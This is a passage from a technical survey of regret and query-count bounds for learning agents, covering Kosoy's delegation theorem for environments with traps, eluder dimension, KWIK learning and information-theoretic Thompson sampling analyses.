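The delegation term in Kosoy's theorem contains 1/η². One factor of 1/η comes from the number of questions, which is of order ln N/(ηε). The other comes from comparing, within each stretch, an agent that follows the true hypothesis unaided with one that follows it but sometimes delegates. The limit on questions applies to the actual agent, which draws the true hypothesis with a probability that may be as low as η. Kosoy must divide by η to apply the limit to an agent that always draws the true hypothesis in that stretch. The proof also counts a stretch as a total loss if it contains any delegation, so a single question can count as a loss of up to T units of reward.

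Kosoy's choices for η and T both shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the list gets longer. Substituting them into the theorem gives the following powers of N, leaving out logarithms.

| Term | What causes the loss | Power of N after substitution |
|---|---|---|
| ηN | discarding the truth | N^(1/2) |
| t/T | ending a stretch in a poor state | N^(1/2) |
| √((1−γ)·T·ln N/η) | following a wrong hypothesis | none |
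| ((1−γ)·T·ln N/η²)·(1/ε + \|A\|) | delegating | N^(1/2) |

These terms bound the regret averaged over the N hypotheses. To get a guarantee for every hypothesis, Kosoy allows for all of the regret falling on one of them, which would give that hypothesis N times the average. Multiplying N^(1/2) by N gives N^(3/2), the fourth root of N⁶.

Four of the six powers of N therefore come from moving from an average to a worst case. A designer satisfied with low average regret would face only a factor of N². For 100 hypotheses and the other values in the earlier table, the horizon needed for a bound of 0.1·C would fall from 6.9×10¹⁸ steps to 6.9×10¹⁰, or about 2,200 years at one step per second.

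The remaining two powers of N come from the risk of discarding the truth. If that risk were η instead of ηN, the same balancing would leave only ln N in the average bound, provided the horizon was long enough for η to be below 1/N. A better information ratio for rewards would not change the N⁶, because that ratio enters through the third term, which is already smaller than the others.

Part of the exponent comes from an unnecessary step in the proof, which multiplies the average risk of discarding the truth by N. Ville's inequality, a standard result on likelihood ratios, bounds this risk for each hypothesis separately. If a hypothesis is true and the agent starts with a belief of 1/N in it, the probability that this belief ever falls below η is at most ηN. Using this bound for the risk, keeping the factor of N on the other terms, and rebalancing η and T reduces N⁶ to N⁴, which is still infinite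 for an infinite class.

### Bandit bounds without entropy

In bandit problems, the entropy becomes an obstacle only when there are too many actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) removed this obstacle with an idea from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information an approximation requires. An agent doesn't have to identify the truth exactly, only a hypothesis that recommends an action nearly as good.

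The proof divides the hypotheses into M groups, such that acting on one hypothesis when another in the same group is true loses at most δ per step. Regret over n steps is then at most √(Γ·n·ln M) + δ·n. The agent runs ordinary posterior sampling, which does not depend on the groups. The proof compares it on each step with an imaginary agent that tries to learn only which group contains the true hypothesis. The imaginary agent's regret on that step is lower by at most δ, and it gains no more information about the group than the real agent does. A larger δ allows fewer groups but increases the δ·n term, so the best δ depends on n.

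For a linear bandit with d features, (1/δ + 1)^d groups are enough, which gives a regret of at most d·√(n·ln(3 + 3√(2n)/d)). This bound, from Dong and Van Roy, doesn't depend on the number of actions. With ten features and 10,000 steps, it is about 1,950. Russo and Van Roy's bound is lower until there are about 10³³ equally likely actions, but it grows without limit as more are added.

Dong and Van Roy wrote their proof for finite sets. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025) extended it to continuous sets in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*. If similar actions always have similar expected rewards, the entropy is replaced by the logarithm of a covering number, which is the number of actions needed so that every other action lies close to one of them.

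### Extensions to reinforcement learning

These ideas took longer to extend to environments with states. *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu and Van Roy, 2019) gave an early result relating an agent's performance in each period to the information it gained about the environment. For MDPs, the result required a particular form of prior and other assumptions.

Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement of a particular form but still assumed that the prior is independent across the time steps of an episode. They showed that with S states, |A| actions and episodes of h steps, the information ratio per episode is at most 2·S·|A|·h³. The agent can gain at most 2·S²·|A|·h·ln(S·L·h) nats of information over L episodes, even though the class contains every possible transition rule and is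 therefore infinite. The bound is finite because a limited number of episodes can reveal only a limited amount about a continuous quantity.

They also proposed a sharper bound, in which the agent learns a simplified surrogate of the environment. In *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues found an error in the proof that suitable surrogates exist and fixed it by constructing them differently. Their own bound replaces the entropy with a dimension of the space of environments, which measures how fast the number of surrogates grows as the approximation becomes finer. This bound holds only if the agent's posterior converges on the truth, and only after enough episodes.

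Other work lets the designer choose how much the agent learns. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bound due to Arumugam and Van Roy for an agent that aims to identify a compressed version of the environment. A coarser version takes less information to identify but adds a loss in every episode. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) uses coverings to obtain sublinear regret in continuous, unbounded state spaces.

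Goo and Hong (2026) proved the sharpest result for finite MDPs without using the information ratio. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, they show that plain posterior sampling has an average regret of order √(S·|A|·h³·L) over L episodes, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the prior. No algorithm can do better against the worst prior once L is large. The bound doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses. They also show that information-ratio proofs can overstate the regret when they bound the ratio and the entropy separately, because the prior that makes one large may make the other small. In one of their examples, multiplying the two worst cases overstates the regret by a polynomial factor.

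### The step these refinements leave untouched

In the settings studied by Hao and Lattimore, Moradipari and colleagues, and Goo and Hong, the agent returns to its starting point after every episode, so a trap can ruin at most the rest of one episode. Their agents also have no advisor. If their methods carried over to Kosoy's setting, they could replace the ln N in the theorem and improve the reward term, but the powers of N come from elsewhere. The lower limit on the information gained from a delegation, including its factor of η, would not change, and neither would the risk of discarding the true hypothesis.

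Grouping hypotheses by reward doesn't fix the delegation step, because two hypotheses can agree closely on rewards and disagree about what is safe. In the earlier pair of panels, A is harmless under the first hypothesis and kills once in a million presses under the second. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 per press under both, and add a harmless button C that gives 0.99. In episodes of 100 steps, A is the better button under both hypotheses, since the risk of death lowers expected reward by only about 0.005, while always pressing C instead would lower it by about 1. Dong and Van Roy's criterion, applied to whole episodes, would put the two hypotheses in the same group even with δ = 0.

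Without resets, A is unsafe under the second hypothesis, so a sane advisor would never press it. Under the first, the advisor would press A with probability above ε if it is the only optimal action. Kosoy's agent has to know which hypothesis is true before pressing A, but the group doesn't distinguish between them. If the agent treats A as forbidden whenever it is forbidden under at least one hypothesis in the group, it may keep asking after it has learned everything it can from the groups. It may destroy the panel if it instead treats A as allowed whenever at least one hypothesis permits it.

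The threshold also fails in a continuous class. Each hypothesis there has a belief of zero, so an agent that dropped everything below η would drop the entire class before its first step. Groups of hypotheses can have positive belief, but to limit the number of questions, the agent would still have to learn some minimum amount from each question about which group is right, and in some classes it learns almost nothing from a question.

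## Eluder dimension as a measure of infinite classes

An infinite class can still be easy to learn. If a single unknown number governs every button on a panel, measuring one button determines the rest, even though there is a continuum of hypotheses. The difficulty depends on how much earlier observations reveal about later ones. Russo and Van Roy (2013) quantify this for bandit problems in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They illustrate their measure with a politician who hides a position from reporters but has to tell them something new each time. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements the politician can make before the reporters can work out the rest.

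### Counting surprises

Take a class F of functions, each of which predicts a number, such as an average reward, for every input. Fix a scale ε. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in F that satisfy

√( (f(x₁) − g(x₁))² + … + (f(xₙ) − g(xₙ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε. In words, functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs must nearly agree on x too. Otherwise x is ε-independent, and it can still surprise a learner who has seen all the earlier inputs.

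The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input is ε′-independent of those before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

If there are |X| possible inputs, the eluder dimension is at most |X|. Each input can count toward the dimension only once, because functions that nearly agreed on an input earlier will nearly agree on it when it is repeated. For a panel with two buttons that pay out with unknown probabilities, the dimension is therefore at most 2, however many combinations of probabilities are possible.

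Linear functions have a small dimension even when there are infinitely many inputs. Consider f(x) = θx, where the slope θ and the input x both lie between −1 and 1, and let ε = 0.01. Two slopes differ by at most 2, so their outputs can't differ by more than 0.01 at an input smaller than 0.005 in magnitude. A larger input is a surprise exactly when its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier inputs, so each surprise more than doubles that sum. Since no input exceeds 1 in magnitude, the longest sequence of surprises has 17 inputs. At ε = 0.0001, it has 30.

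With d features, such a sequence can run along each of d perpendicular directions, and the dimension is of order d·ln(1/ε). *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives the explicit upper bound

(3de/(e−1)) · ln(3 + 12W²B²/ε²) + 1,

where W and B limit the lengths of the parameter and feature vectors. For ten features, W = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 556. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, include a proof that no bound of a smaller order is possible.

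The dimension is large when the result of one input gives little information about the others. Suppose a panel has n buttons and at most one of them gives a reward. Pressing a button that gives no reward eliminates only one hypothesis, so the dimension is n. Russo and Van Roy use nearly the same example to explain why they needed a new measure. The VC dimension, a standard measure for learning from randomly drawn inputs, is only 1 here, since no hypothesis has two rewarding buttons. A learner who only has to predict the rewards of random buttons can always answer "nothing" and be wrong at most one time in n, but a learner who has to find the rewarding button may need to try them all.

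### From surprises to regret

Russo and Van Roy's bound covers posterior sampling and optimistic learners. An optimistic learner keeps a confidence set of the functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best fit. On each step, it takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any function in the set.

The width of the set at an action is the largest difference between the predictions of any two functions in the set for that action. As long as the set contains the true function, the learner's regret on a step is at most the width at the action it takes. This is because the prediction that led the learner to choose the action is at least as high as the true reward of the best action, and the true reward of the chosen action is within one width of that prediction. For posterior sampling, the same bound holds on average over the prior, because the sampled function and the true one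 have the same distribution given the data.

If the rewards contain no noise, all functions left in the set agree exactly on past actions. A width above ε at a new action then means that the action is ε-independent of the past ones, and this can happen at most as many times as the eluder dimension.

With noise, a surprise can recur until the learner has averaged the noise out. Suppose the confidence set contains the functions whose squared distance from the best fit, summed over past actions, is at most β. Russo and Van Roy show that the width exceeds ε on at most (4β/ε² + 1)d steps, where d is the eluder dimension. For β = 5, ε = 0.1 and d = 20, this is about 40,000 steps.

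β has to be large enough that noise is unlikely to push the truth out of the set. For a finite class, it grows with ln(N/δ), where δ controls the chance of failure. For an infinite class, a covering number takes the place of N. Here it counts the functions needed for every function in the class to be within some distance α of one of them at every input. If a button pays with an unknown probability, the 50 values 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 form a cover at α = 0.01. Ten such buttons with separate probabilities need about 10¹⁷ combinations, but the logarithm of that number is only about 39.

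Adding up the widths over T steps gives a total regret of order

√(eluder dimension · ln(covering number) · T),

up to a logarithmic factor. For linear functions of d features, this is about d·√T, again independent of the number of actions. A small covering number isn't enough by itself. On the panel with 1,000 buttons of which at most one pays, the logarithm of the covering number is about 7, but the eluder dimension is 1,000.

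A confidence set serves much the same purpose as the discard threshold η in Kosoy's algorithm, but extra caution has a far smaller effect here. Halving δ adds only a constant to β, while halving η doubles Kosoy's limit on the average number of delegations. The eluder dimension can also limit a learner's use of an expert. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022) uses it to bound the number of iterations of an expert-querying algorithm.

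### Adding states

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) extended the bound to MDPs. An input is now a state-action pair, and the function returns the expected next state as a vector. The learner uses posterior sampling, with one draw per episode.

Its regret is the sum of a term for learning rewards and a term for learning transitions. Ignoring logarithms, each is of order √(d_K·d_E·T), where d_E is the eluder dimension at scale 1/T and d_K is the Kolmogorov dimension. The Kolmogorov dimension is the limit of ln(covering number at scale α)/ln(1/α) as α shrinks to zero. For example, it is 1 for one unknown probability and 10 for ten separate ones.

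The best earlier bounds for finite MDPs grew with the number of states, so they were useless for continuous state spaces. Osband and Van Roy's bound covers such cases, including systems with n continuous coordinates, linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. For that kind of system, the regret bound is of order n²·√T, multiplied by constants that depend on the system.

The transition term also contains a factor that measures how strongly future value depends on the expected next state. This factor stays finite in a finite MDP even if an action is fatal, because the agent starts afresh after each episode.

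### Kosoy's bound without resets

Kosoy adapted the result to an agent that acts forever without resets, in environments with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the rewards, and its hypotheses are transition rules. The bound uses three dimensions of the hypothesis class:

- The RVO dimension, D_RVO, which Kosoy named after Russo, Van Roy and Osband, is a variant of the eluder dimension. It allows a different yardstick for measuring disagreement at each input, and takes the longest sequence that any choice of yardsticks permits.
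- The Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, D_MB, describes how fast the logarithm of the covering number grows, as the Kolmogorov dimension does. It is 0 for a finite class.
- The local dimension, D_loc, concerns a single state and action. Collect the next-state distributions that all the hypotheses predict there, and find the dimension of the space they span. D_loc is the largest value over all states and actions.

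The RVO dimension is at most the number of inputs, |X|, for the same reason as before. For a finite class it is also at most |F|(|F|−1)/2, the number of pairs of hypotheses. Each surprise requires a pair that has agreed so far and now disagrees, and a pair that has disagreed once can't provide another surprise. Ten hypotheses therefore allow at most 45 surprises. Kosoy was unsure whether the bound for finite classes could be improved. Li and colleagues note that the original eluder dimension can reach the number of pairs. The RVO dimension is never smaller than the original, so it can reach that number too. Li and colleagues also show that the limit falls to |F|−1 if one member of every pair has to be the true function.

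Kosoy's theorem states that, as γ approaches 1, there are policies whose regret, averaged over the prior, is at most

C · τ · D_loc · √( (D_MB + 1) · D_RVO · (1−γ) · ln(1/(1−γ)) )

for some constant C.

The factor τ is the most undiscounted reward an agent can lose by being in the worst state instead of the best one, under any hypothesis in the class. On the forgiving panel, where a wrong press wastes one step, τ is 1. On the fatal panel, the loss grows without limit as the horizon grows, so τ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Assuming that τ is finite is slightly stronger than assuming that no hypothesis contains a trap, because it also excludes environments where luck can leave the agent permanently worse off whatever it does.

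For example, suppose an agent moves around a ring of 100 cells, one of which pays a reward of 1 per step. At each step, the agent can wait or try to move to the next cell in either direction. Every attempted move succeeds with the same unknown probability p, which lies between 0.1 and 1, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. From the farthest cell, the agent needs 50 successful moves, which take 500 attempts on average if p = 0.1, so τ is 500. D_MB is 1 because there is one unknown number, and D_loc is 2 because a move has two possible outcomes. If p could be as low as 0, τ would be infinite. It would still be infinite if only p = 0 were excluded, because p could be arbitrarily close to 0. So a continuous class can have infinite τ even if none of its members contains a trap.

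The ordinary eluder dimension of the ring is 1, since estimating p in one cell settles it for all the others. The RVO dimension, however, is 200, the number of combinations of a cell and a direction. This is because one can choose a finer yardstick for each new combination, so that an estimate of p precise enough for the earlier ones is never precise enough for the next. Kosoy's definition can therefore count the places where an unknown number matters, even if there is only one such number. A narrower definition would suffice for Kosoy's proof, which fixes one yardstick per input and rescales them all together. That would probably reduce the dimension of the ring to 1.

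### What the faster rate buys

Apart from the logarithm, this regret bound shrinks as the square root of 1−γ, while Kosoy's bound for environments with traps shrinks only as the fourth root. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten requires a horizon roughly 100 times longer without traps, but 10,000 times longer with them. At a horizon of 10¹² steps, ignoring the other factors, this bound allows a loss of about 5 million units of reward, compared with a billion under Kosoy's.

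Traps may not explain the whole difference. For deterministic environments without traps or resets, Kosoy's earlier bound, based on the entropy of the prior, shrank only as the cube root of 1−γ. The eluder argument improved the rate, but unlike the earlier bound, the new one does not get smaller when the agent starts out nearly certain.

The new theorem is also weaker than the finite one in two respects. It holds only in the limit of long horizons, although Kosoy notes that the proof yields a more complicated bound for a fixed γ. It also bounds only average regret. With N hypotheses, multiplying the average by N gives a guarantee for every hypothesis, but this doesn't work for a continuum, so the agent may do badly under hypotheses that have little weight in the prior.

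D_loc can be very large in environments made of many parts. If a state consists of 20 cells, each on or off, there are about a million states, and D_loc can be nearly that large when all the cells can change at once. To avoid this, Kosoy replaces each step with 20 smaller steps that change one cell at a time, so each smaller step has only two possible outcomes. Kosoy hoped to build on the theorem to obtain a similar bound for delegation in environments with traps.

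### A single neuron

Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension can be very large even for a neural network with a single unit. The unit, a ReLU, adds an offset to a weighted sum of its d inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the true function is 0 everywhere. Choose a set of directions, represented by vectors of length 1, so that the inner product of any two is at most 1−ε. For each direction u, consider the unit

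f_u(x) = max(⟨u, x⟩ − (1−ε), 0).

The function's output is ε at u and 0 at every other direction in the set. A learner who has tested all but one of the directions and seen only zeros still can't rule out a peak at the last one. Each new direction can therefore surprise the learner, just as each new button could on the panel where at most one button gives a reward.

Space in d dimensions has room for exponentially many such directions. If R limits the combined length of the weights and the offset, the eluder dimension is at least (R/(4ε))^(d/2). With ten inputs, R = 2 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is about 312 million. For linear functions with ten features and the same limit on the weights, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of about 620. The unit has only 11 adjustable numbers, so its covering number is modest, and the logarithm of that number does not reflect the large eluder dimension.

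Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently found an exponential lower bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) samples to find a nearly best input for such a unit, even if the rewards contain no noise. The eluder dimension therefore does not exaggerate the difficulty in this case. With ten inputs (d = 10) and ε = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 100 million samples.

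Dong and colleagues also show that when the learner's class consists of two-layer networks, an optimistic learner needs exponentially many samples even if the true reward function is linear, and so easy to learn. The learner keeps searching for narrow peaks that its class allows but that don't exist. Enlarging the class to make realizability more plausible can therefore make learning harder. Dong and colleagues respond by setting a weaker goal for their algorithm, which only has to find a local maximum, where small changes to the action don't improve the reward.

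### Which classes stay small

Not all nonlinear classes have such a large eluder dimension. Russo and Van Roy also bound the dimension of generalised linear models, which pass a linear function through a fixed increasing curve. The bound is of order d·r²·ln(1/ε), where r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. A ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so r is infinite. Li and colleagues' construction shows that the requirement for r to be finite can't simply be dropped.

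A class can have a small eluder dimension even if no low-dimensional generalised linear model can represent it. Parity functions are an example. Each one returns whether the number of ones in some subset of d bits is even or odd. There are 2^d of these functions, but the eluder dimension of the class is at most d because parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2. With 20 bits, the class has about a million hypotheses and an eluder dimension of at most 20, while a generalised linear model with an increasing curve would need at least 1,023 dimensions to represent it.

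For functions with only two possible values, Li and colleagues identified the two patterns that make the eluder dimension infinite. One is the panel on which at most one button pays, and the other is a threshold. Suppose a machine breaks if a dial reaches some unknown setting, and an operator raises the dial one notch at a time. After each harmless setting, the operator still does not know whether the next will break the machine, so a dial with n settings allows n surprises. If neither pattern can appear in a class at more than m inputs, the eluder dimension is at most 4^m.

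The eluder dimension is defined by the worst possible order of inputs. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, studied a bandit problem in which situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution. Their measure, the disagreement coefficient, reflects how likely the learner is to meet a situation on which nearly correct functions disagree with the truth. For linear functions, one version of it is at most d, without the factor ln(1/ε). But this advantage depends on the learner's actions not influencing which situations arrive, and an agent that moves through an environment partly determines what it meets next.

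### Refinements since 2024

Much of the recent work on the eluder dimension concerns the slope ratio r. The logistic curve, which converts a score into a probability, is nearly flat at extreme scores, so r can be large. For scores between −10 and 10, the curve's steepest slope is about 5,500 times its shallowest, and Russo and Van Roy's bound contains the square of that ratio, about 30 million.

*Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this factor by counting surprises only among functions already close to the truth. For a logistic model with scores up to S, the localised dimension is of order d·ln(1 + S²/ε). The paper also proves that a version of the dimension without localisation must grow exponentially with S, but the constants in this result are so small that the growth becomes noticeable only when S and d reach the thousands.

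The localised dimension still applies only once the learner is close to the truth. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, object that in the 2025 version of this analysis, the regret from the initial phase grows linearly with the number of steps for generalised linear models, which would make the bound useless. The corrected 2026 version gives an explicit bound for the logistic model. The additional regret in that bound is proportional to e^S, apart from smaller factors, and grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

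Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose a measure for learners that see only which of two options someone prefers. It removes the slope factor from the main term of the regret bound, but the factor remains in a smaller term. They assume that the true reward function is in the class, that rewards are bounded, and that the probability of preferring an option is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Neither refinement covers the ReLU, because part of its curve is flat, which makes the slope factor infinite.

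Other new measures are closely related to the eluder dimension. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses one called the "squared eluder coefficient". The measure in *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) is at most the eluder dimension, up to logarithmic factors, and the paper also bounds it in other settings, such as discrete action sets.

For ReLU networks, progress has come from changing the algorithm and restricting the class. In *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024) achieved regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for networks with one layer of ReLU units. They assume that each unit's weight vector has length 1, that no two of these vectors are nearly equal or nearly opposite, and that the network adds up the units' outputs. The units also have no offset, so each one is active for half of all possible input directions. This means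 that each unit can be identified quickly from random inputs, and that the narrow peaks in Li and colleagues' construction can't occur.

The algorithm starts by choosing actions at random until it has a good estimate of every unit's weights. It can then identify which units are active near the best action and switch to a method for linear bandits, because the network is linear as long as the same units stay active. The initial phase may be long because the error bound for the weights shrinks only as the eighth root of the number of random actions, so halving it takes 256 times as many. Those actions only lose some reward in a bandit problem, but any one of them could be fatal in an environment with traps.

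## How many questions are needed when no mistake is allowed

An agent facing traps can't always learn safely by making mistakes. To isolate the effect of this restriction, one can leave out rewards and planning and consider a learner that must, at each step, either answer correctly or ask.

### Answer correctly or ask

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a setting in which no mistake is allowed. The learner knows a class of functions that contains the true function. On each step, an adversary chooses an input, and the learner either predicts the output to within a tolerance ε or replies "I don't know". If it replies "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise. The run fails if any prediction is outside the tolerance, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The goal is to limit the total number of "I don't know" replies, however long the run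 lasts.

The motivation was reinforcement learning, where an agent's behaviour affects which inputs it meets later. A bound that holds for inputs chosen by an adversary also holds for inputs affected by the agent. Saying "I don't know" amounts to delegating, but this learner has no equivalent of the harmless button C, which lets an agent stay out of danger without asking.

If the class is finite and there is no noise, the learner can avoid mistakes with a simple algorithm. It keeps a list of all functions that fit the answers so far. If they all predict the same output, it gives that output, and otherwise it asks. Every question removes at least one function, so N functions require at most N−1 questions. Kosoy's agent applies much the same rule, acting alone only if every surviving hypothesis permits the action.

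Li, Littman and Walsh illustrate this with a bar where one regular patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With 20 patrons, there are about a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so someone who wants to predict fights without error needs to ask at most 379 questions.

Some infinite classes also need few questions. If the output is an unknown weighted sum of d known features and there is no noise, d questions are enough, because the learner can work out the output for any input whose features are a linear combination of those it has already asked about. If the output is the distance to an unknown point in the plane, three questions are enough. Noise raises these numbers considerably. To estimate a single unknown probability to within 0.01, with a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm needs about 26,500 questions.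 For noisy weighted sums, the bound is of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms, where ε is the allowed error.

### One fatal panel in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has 1,023 rooms, each with a panel on which button A is either harmless or fatal, and at most one panel is fatal. This gives 1,024 hypotheses, one in which every panel is harmless and one for each room that might contain the fatal panel. If 0 means harmless and 1 means fatal, the class consists of the function that is 0 everywhere and the 1,023 functions that are 1 in exactly one room.

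A learner that is allowed mistakes can limit itself to one by predicting "harmless" in every room until it is wrong, at which point it knows the truth. If no mistake is allowed, the learner has to ask in every new room, because the harmless panels it has seen so far fit both the hypothesis that no panel is fatal and the hypothesis that this one is. If all the panels are harmless, it asks 1,023 times, which is N−1.

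Allowing a small chance of failure barely reduces the number of questions. Suppose the learner may fail with probability at most δ, whichever hypothesis is true, and suppose all the panels are harmless. In any given room, the probability that it answers "harmless" without asking can be at most δ, because it would do the same if that room were the fatal one. The same limit applies to answering "fatal" without asking. So it asks in each room with probability at least 1−2δ. For δ = 1%, that is still about 1,003 questions on average.

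Measuring the information gained from each question leads to the same conclusion. If all N = 1,024 hypotheses are equally likely, the learner starts with 6.93 nats of uncertainty. The first question yields only about (1 + ln N)/N = 0.0077 nats on average, because the answer is nearly always "harmless", which rules out just one hypothesis. A question that split the hypotheses evenly would yield about 90 times as much.

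The corridor also fits into Kosoy's setting. Let A give a reward of 1 wherever it is harmless, add a button C that always gives 0.5, and have the agent cycle through the rooms forever in a fixed order. A sane advisor might press A only slightly more often than a fraction ε of the time. The agent has no evidence that A is harmless in a room until it sees the advisor press it there. If every panel is harmless, learning to press A everywhere takes about (N−1)/ε delegations. Kosoy's limit on delegations is of order ln N/(ηε), where the discard threshold η must be below 1/N, so it is at least of order N·ln N/ε. Almost all of that growth with N is unavoidable for this class. No bound that covers every finite class can grow more slowly than linearly in N, and a better bound has to rely on some structure that the corridor lacks.

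Li, Littman and Walsh show that the same problem arises in a much more ordinary case than the corridor, a checklist. Suppose an output is "yes" exactly when certain of n conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which conditions count. A learner that is allowed to err can learn the rule with at most n+1 mistakes, but one that must never err can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with roughly a million questions.

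### What a single mistake buys

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may make at most a few mistakes. Their learner sees the correct answer after every step, whether it asked or not. With one mistake allowed, about √(2N) questions are enough for any class of N hypotheses.

In a slightly cruder version of their algorithm, the learner counts how many surviving functions predict each label on each input. If the smaller group has at least √N members, the learner asks for the label. The answer removes at least √N functions, so this happens at most √N times. Otherwise, the learner predicts the majority label. If that prediction is wrong, fewer than √N functions remain, and the learner can avoid further mistakes by asking fewer than √N more questions.

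With k mistakes allowed, (k+1)·N^(1/(k+1)) questions are enough for N functions. For a million functions, the limit falls from 999,999 questions with no mistakes allowed to about 1,400 with one and 300 with two. With 20 allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time and never ask.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking, where having a second egg greatly reduces the number of drops needed. An agent on the forgiving panel should risk a mistake in order to ask fewer questions, but an agent on a fatal panel can't risk even one.

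### Which measures count questions

Learning theorists have several measures of the size of a class of yes-or-no functions, and they differ sharply on examples like the corridor.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the corridor it is 1, because no function labels two rooms fatal.

The Littlestone dimension is defined by a game. In each round, an adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. At least one function in the class must always fit all the labels declared so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of rounds the adversary can continue against the best possible learner, so it is a lower bound on the number of mistakes. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) uses this to show that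 its own bounds are nearly tight.

The star number of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a base function and, for each input in the set, another function that differs from the base at that input and agrees with it on the rest of the set. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as roughly the number of single-point functions that one can embed in the class. The eluder dimension is defined in almost the same way, but the inputs are ordered, and each function needs to agree with the base only on the inputs before its own.

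For yes-or-no functions without noise, the worst-case number of questions equals the eluder dimension, in the version that uses the true function as the base. A learner that must not err has to ask about an input when some function fits all earlier answers but disagrees with the true function on that input. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of such inputs. Li, Littman and Walsh had left open the problem of finding a dimension that gives bounds for their model, and in this simple case the definition of the eluder dimension coincides with that of the worst-case number of questions.

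The table compares three classes of 1,024 functions each. One is the corridor. The other two, from the previous section, are the dial that breaks a machine at an unknown setting, here with 1,023 settings, and the parity functions, here on ten bits.

| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension (mistakes) | Star number | Eluder dimension (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
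| Dial | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1,023 |
| Parities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The parities are the hardest of the three classes as measured by VC dimension, but a learner that must not make mistakes needs only ten questions for them. It may need a hundred times as many for either of the other classes. The parities need so few because each question either has an answer the learner already knows or rules out exactly half of the remaining functions.

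The star number leaves out the extra questions an agent may need when it can't choose what to ask about. It is the relevant measure for learners that pick which inputs to have labelled from a large pool, and Li and colleagues, in their paper on the eluder dimension, credit Hanneke and Yang with tight bounds for such learners. With the dial, a learner like this could ask about the middle setting, then the middle of the remaining range, and finish in ten questions. But an agent that delegates learns only what the advisor does in the situation the agent is actually in. If the dial rises one notch at a time, the agent may have to ask at every notch. In the corridor, the agent would gain nothing from choosing the order of the rooms.

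The other measures don't determine the number of questions either. Li and colleagues prove that for every m there is a class of eluder dimension m that contains no corridor or dial with more than about log m positions.

### Infinite classes of yes-or-no functions

The number of questions also has a lower limit of log₂N. An adversary can always pick an input on which the surviving functions disagree and give the answer that most of them predict, so each question rules out at most half of them. The parities need exactly log₂N questions, the fewest possible for a class of their size.

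The same argument gives no finite limit if the class is infinite. Hanneke (2024) proved in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* that every infinite class of yes-or-no functions has an infinite eluder dimension, and that no infinite class has both a finite Littlestone dimension and a finite star number. If a learner must never err and the adversary picks the inputs, the number of questions has no upper limit for any infinite class of these functions.

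This rules out some very simple classes, such as all the ways a straight line can divide the plane into a safe half and an unsafe half. This class has a VC dimension of 3, so a learner needs few random examples. But for any number of points on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The class therefore contains a corridor of every length, and its star number is infinite.

Hanneke's result doesn't apply to the infinite classes with small eluder dimensions in the previous section because their outputs are numbers. An exact number can rule out infinitely many hypotheses at once, and with a tolerance ε the learner doesn't have to tell nearly identical functions apart. But an action is either fatal or not, so to benefit from a small eluder dimension, an agent needs a quantity that varies gradually with the situation and assurance that it never has to decide a case right at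 the boundary between fatal and safe.

### Noisy experts and clear-cut choices

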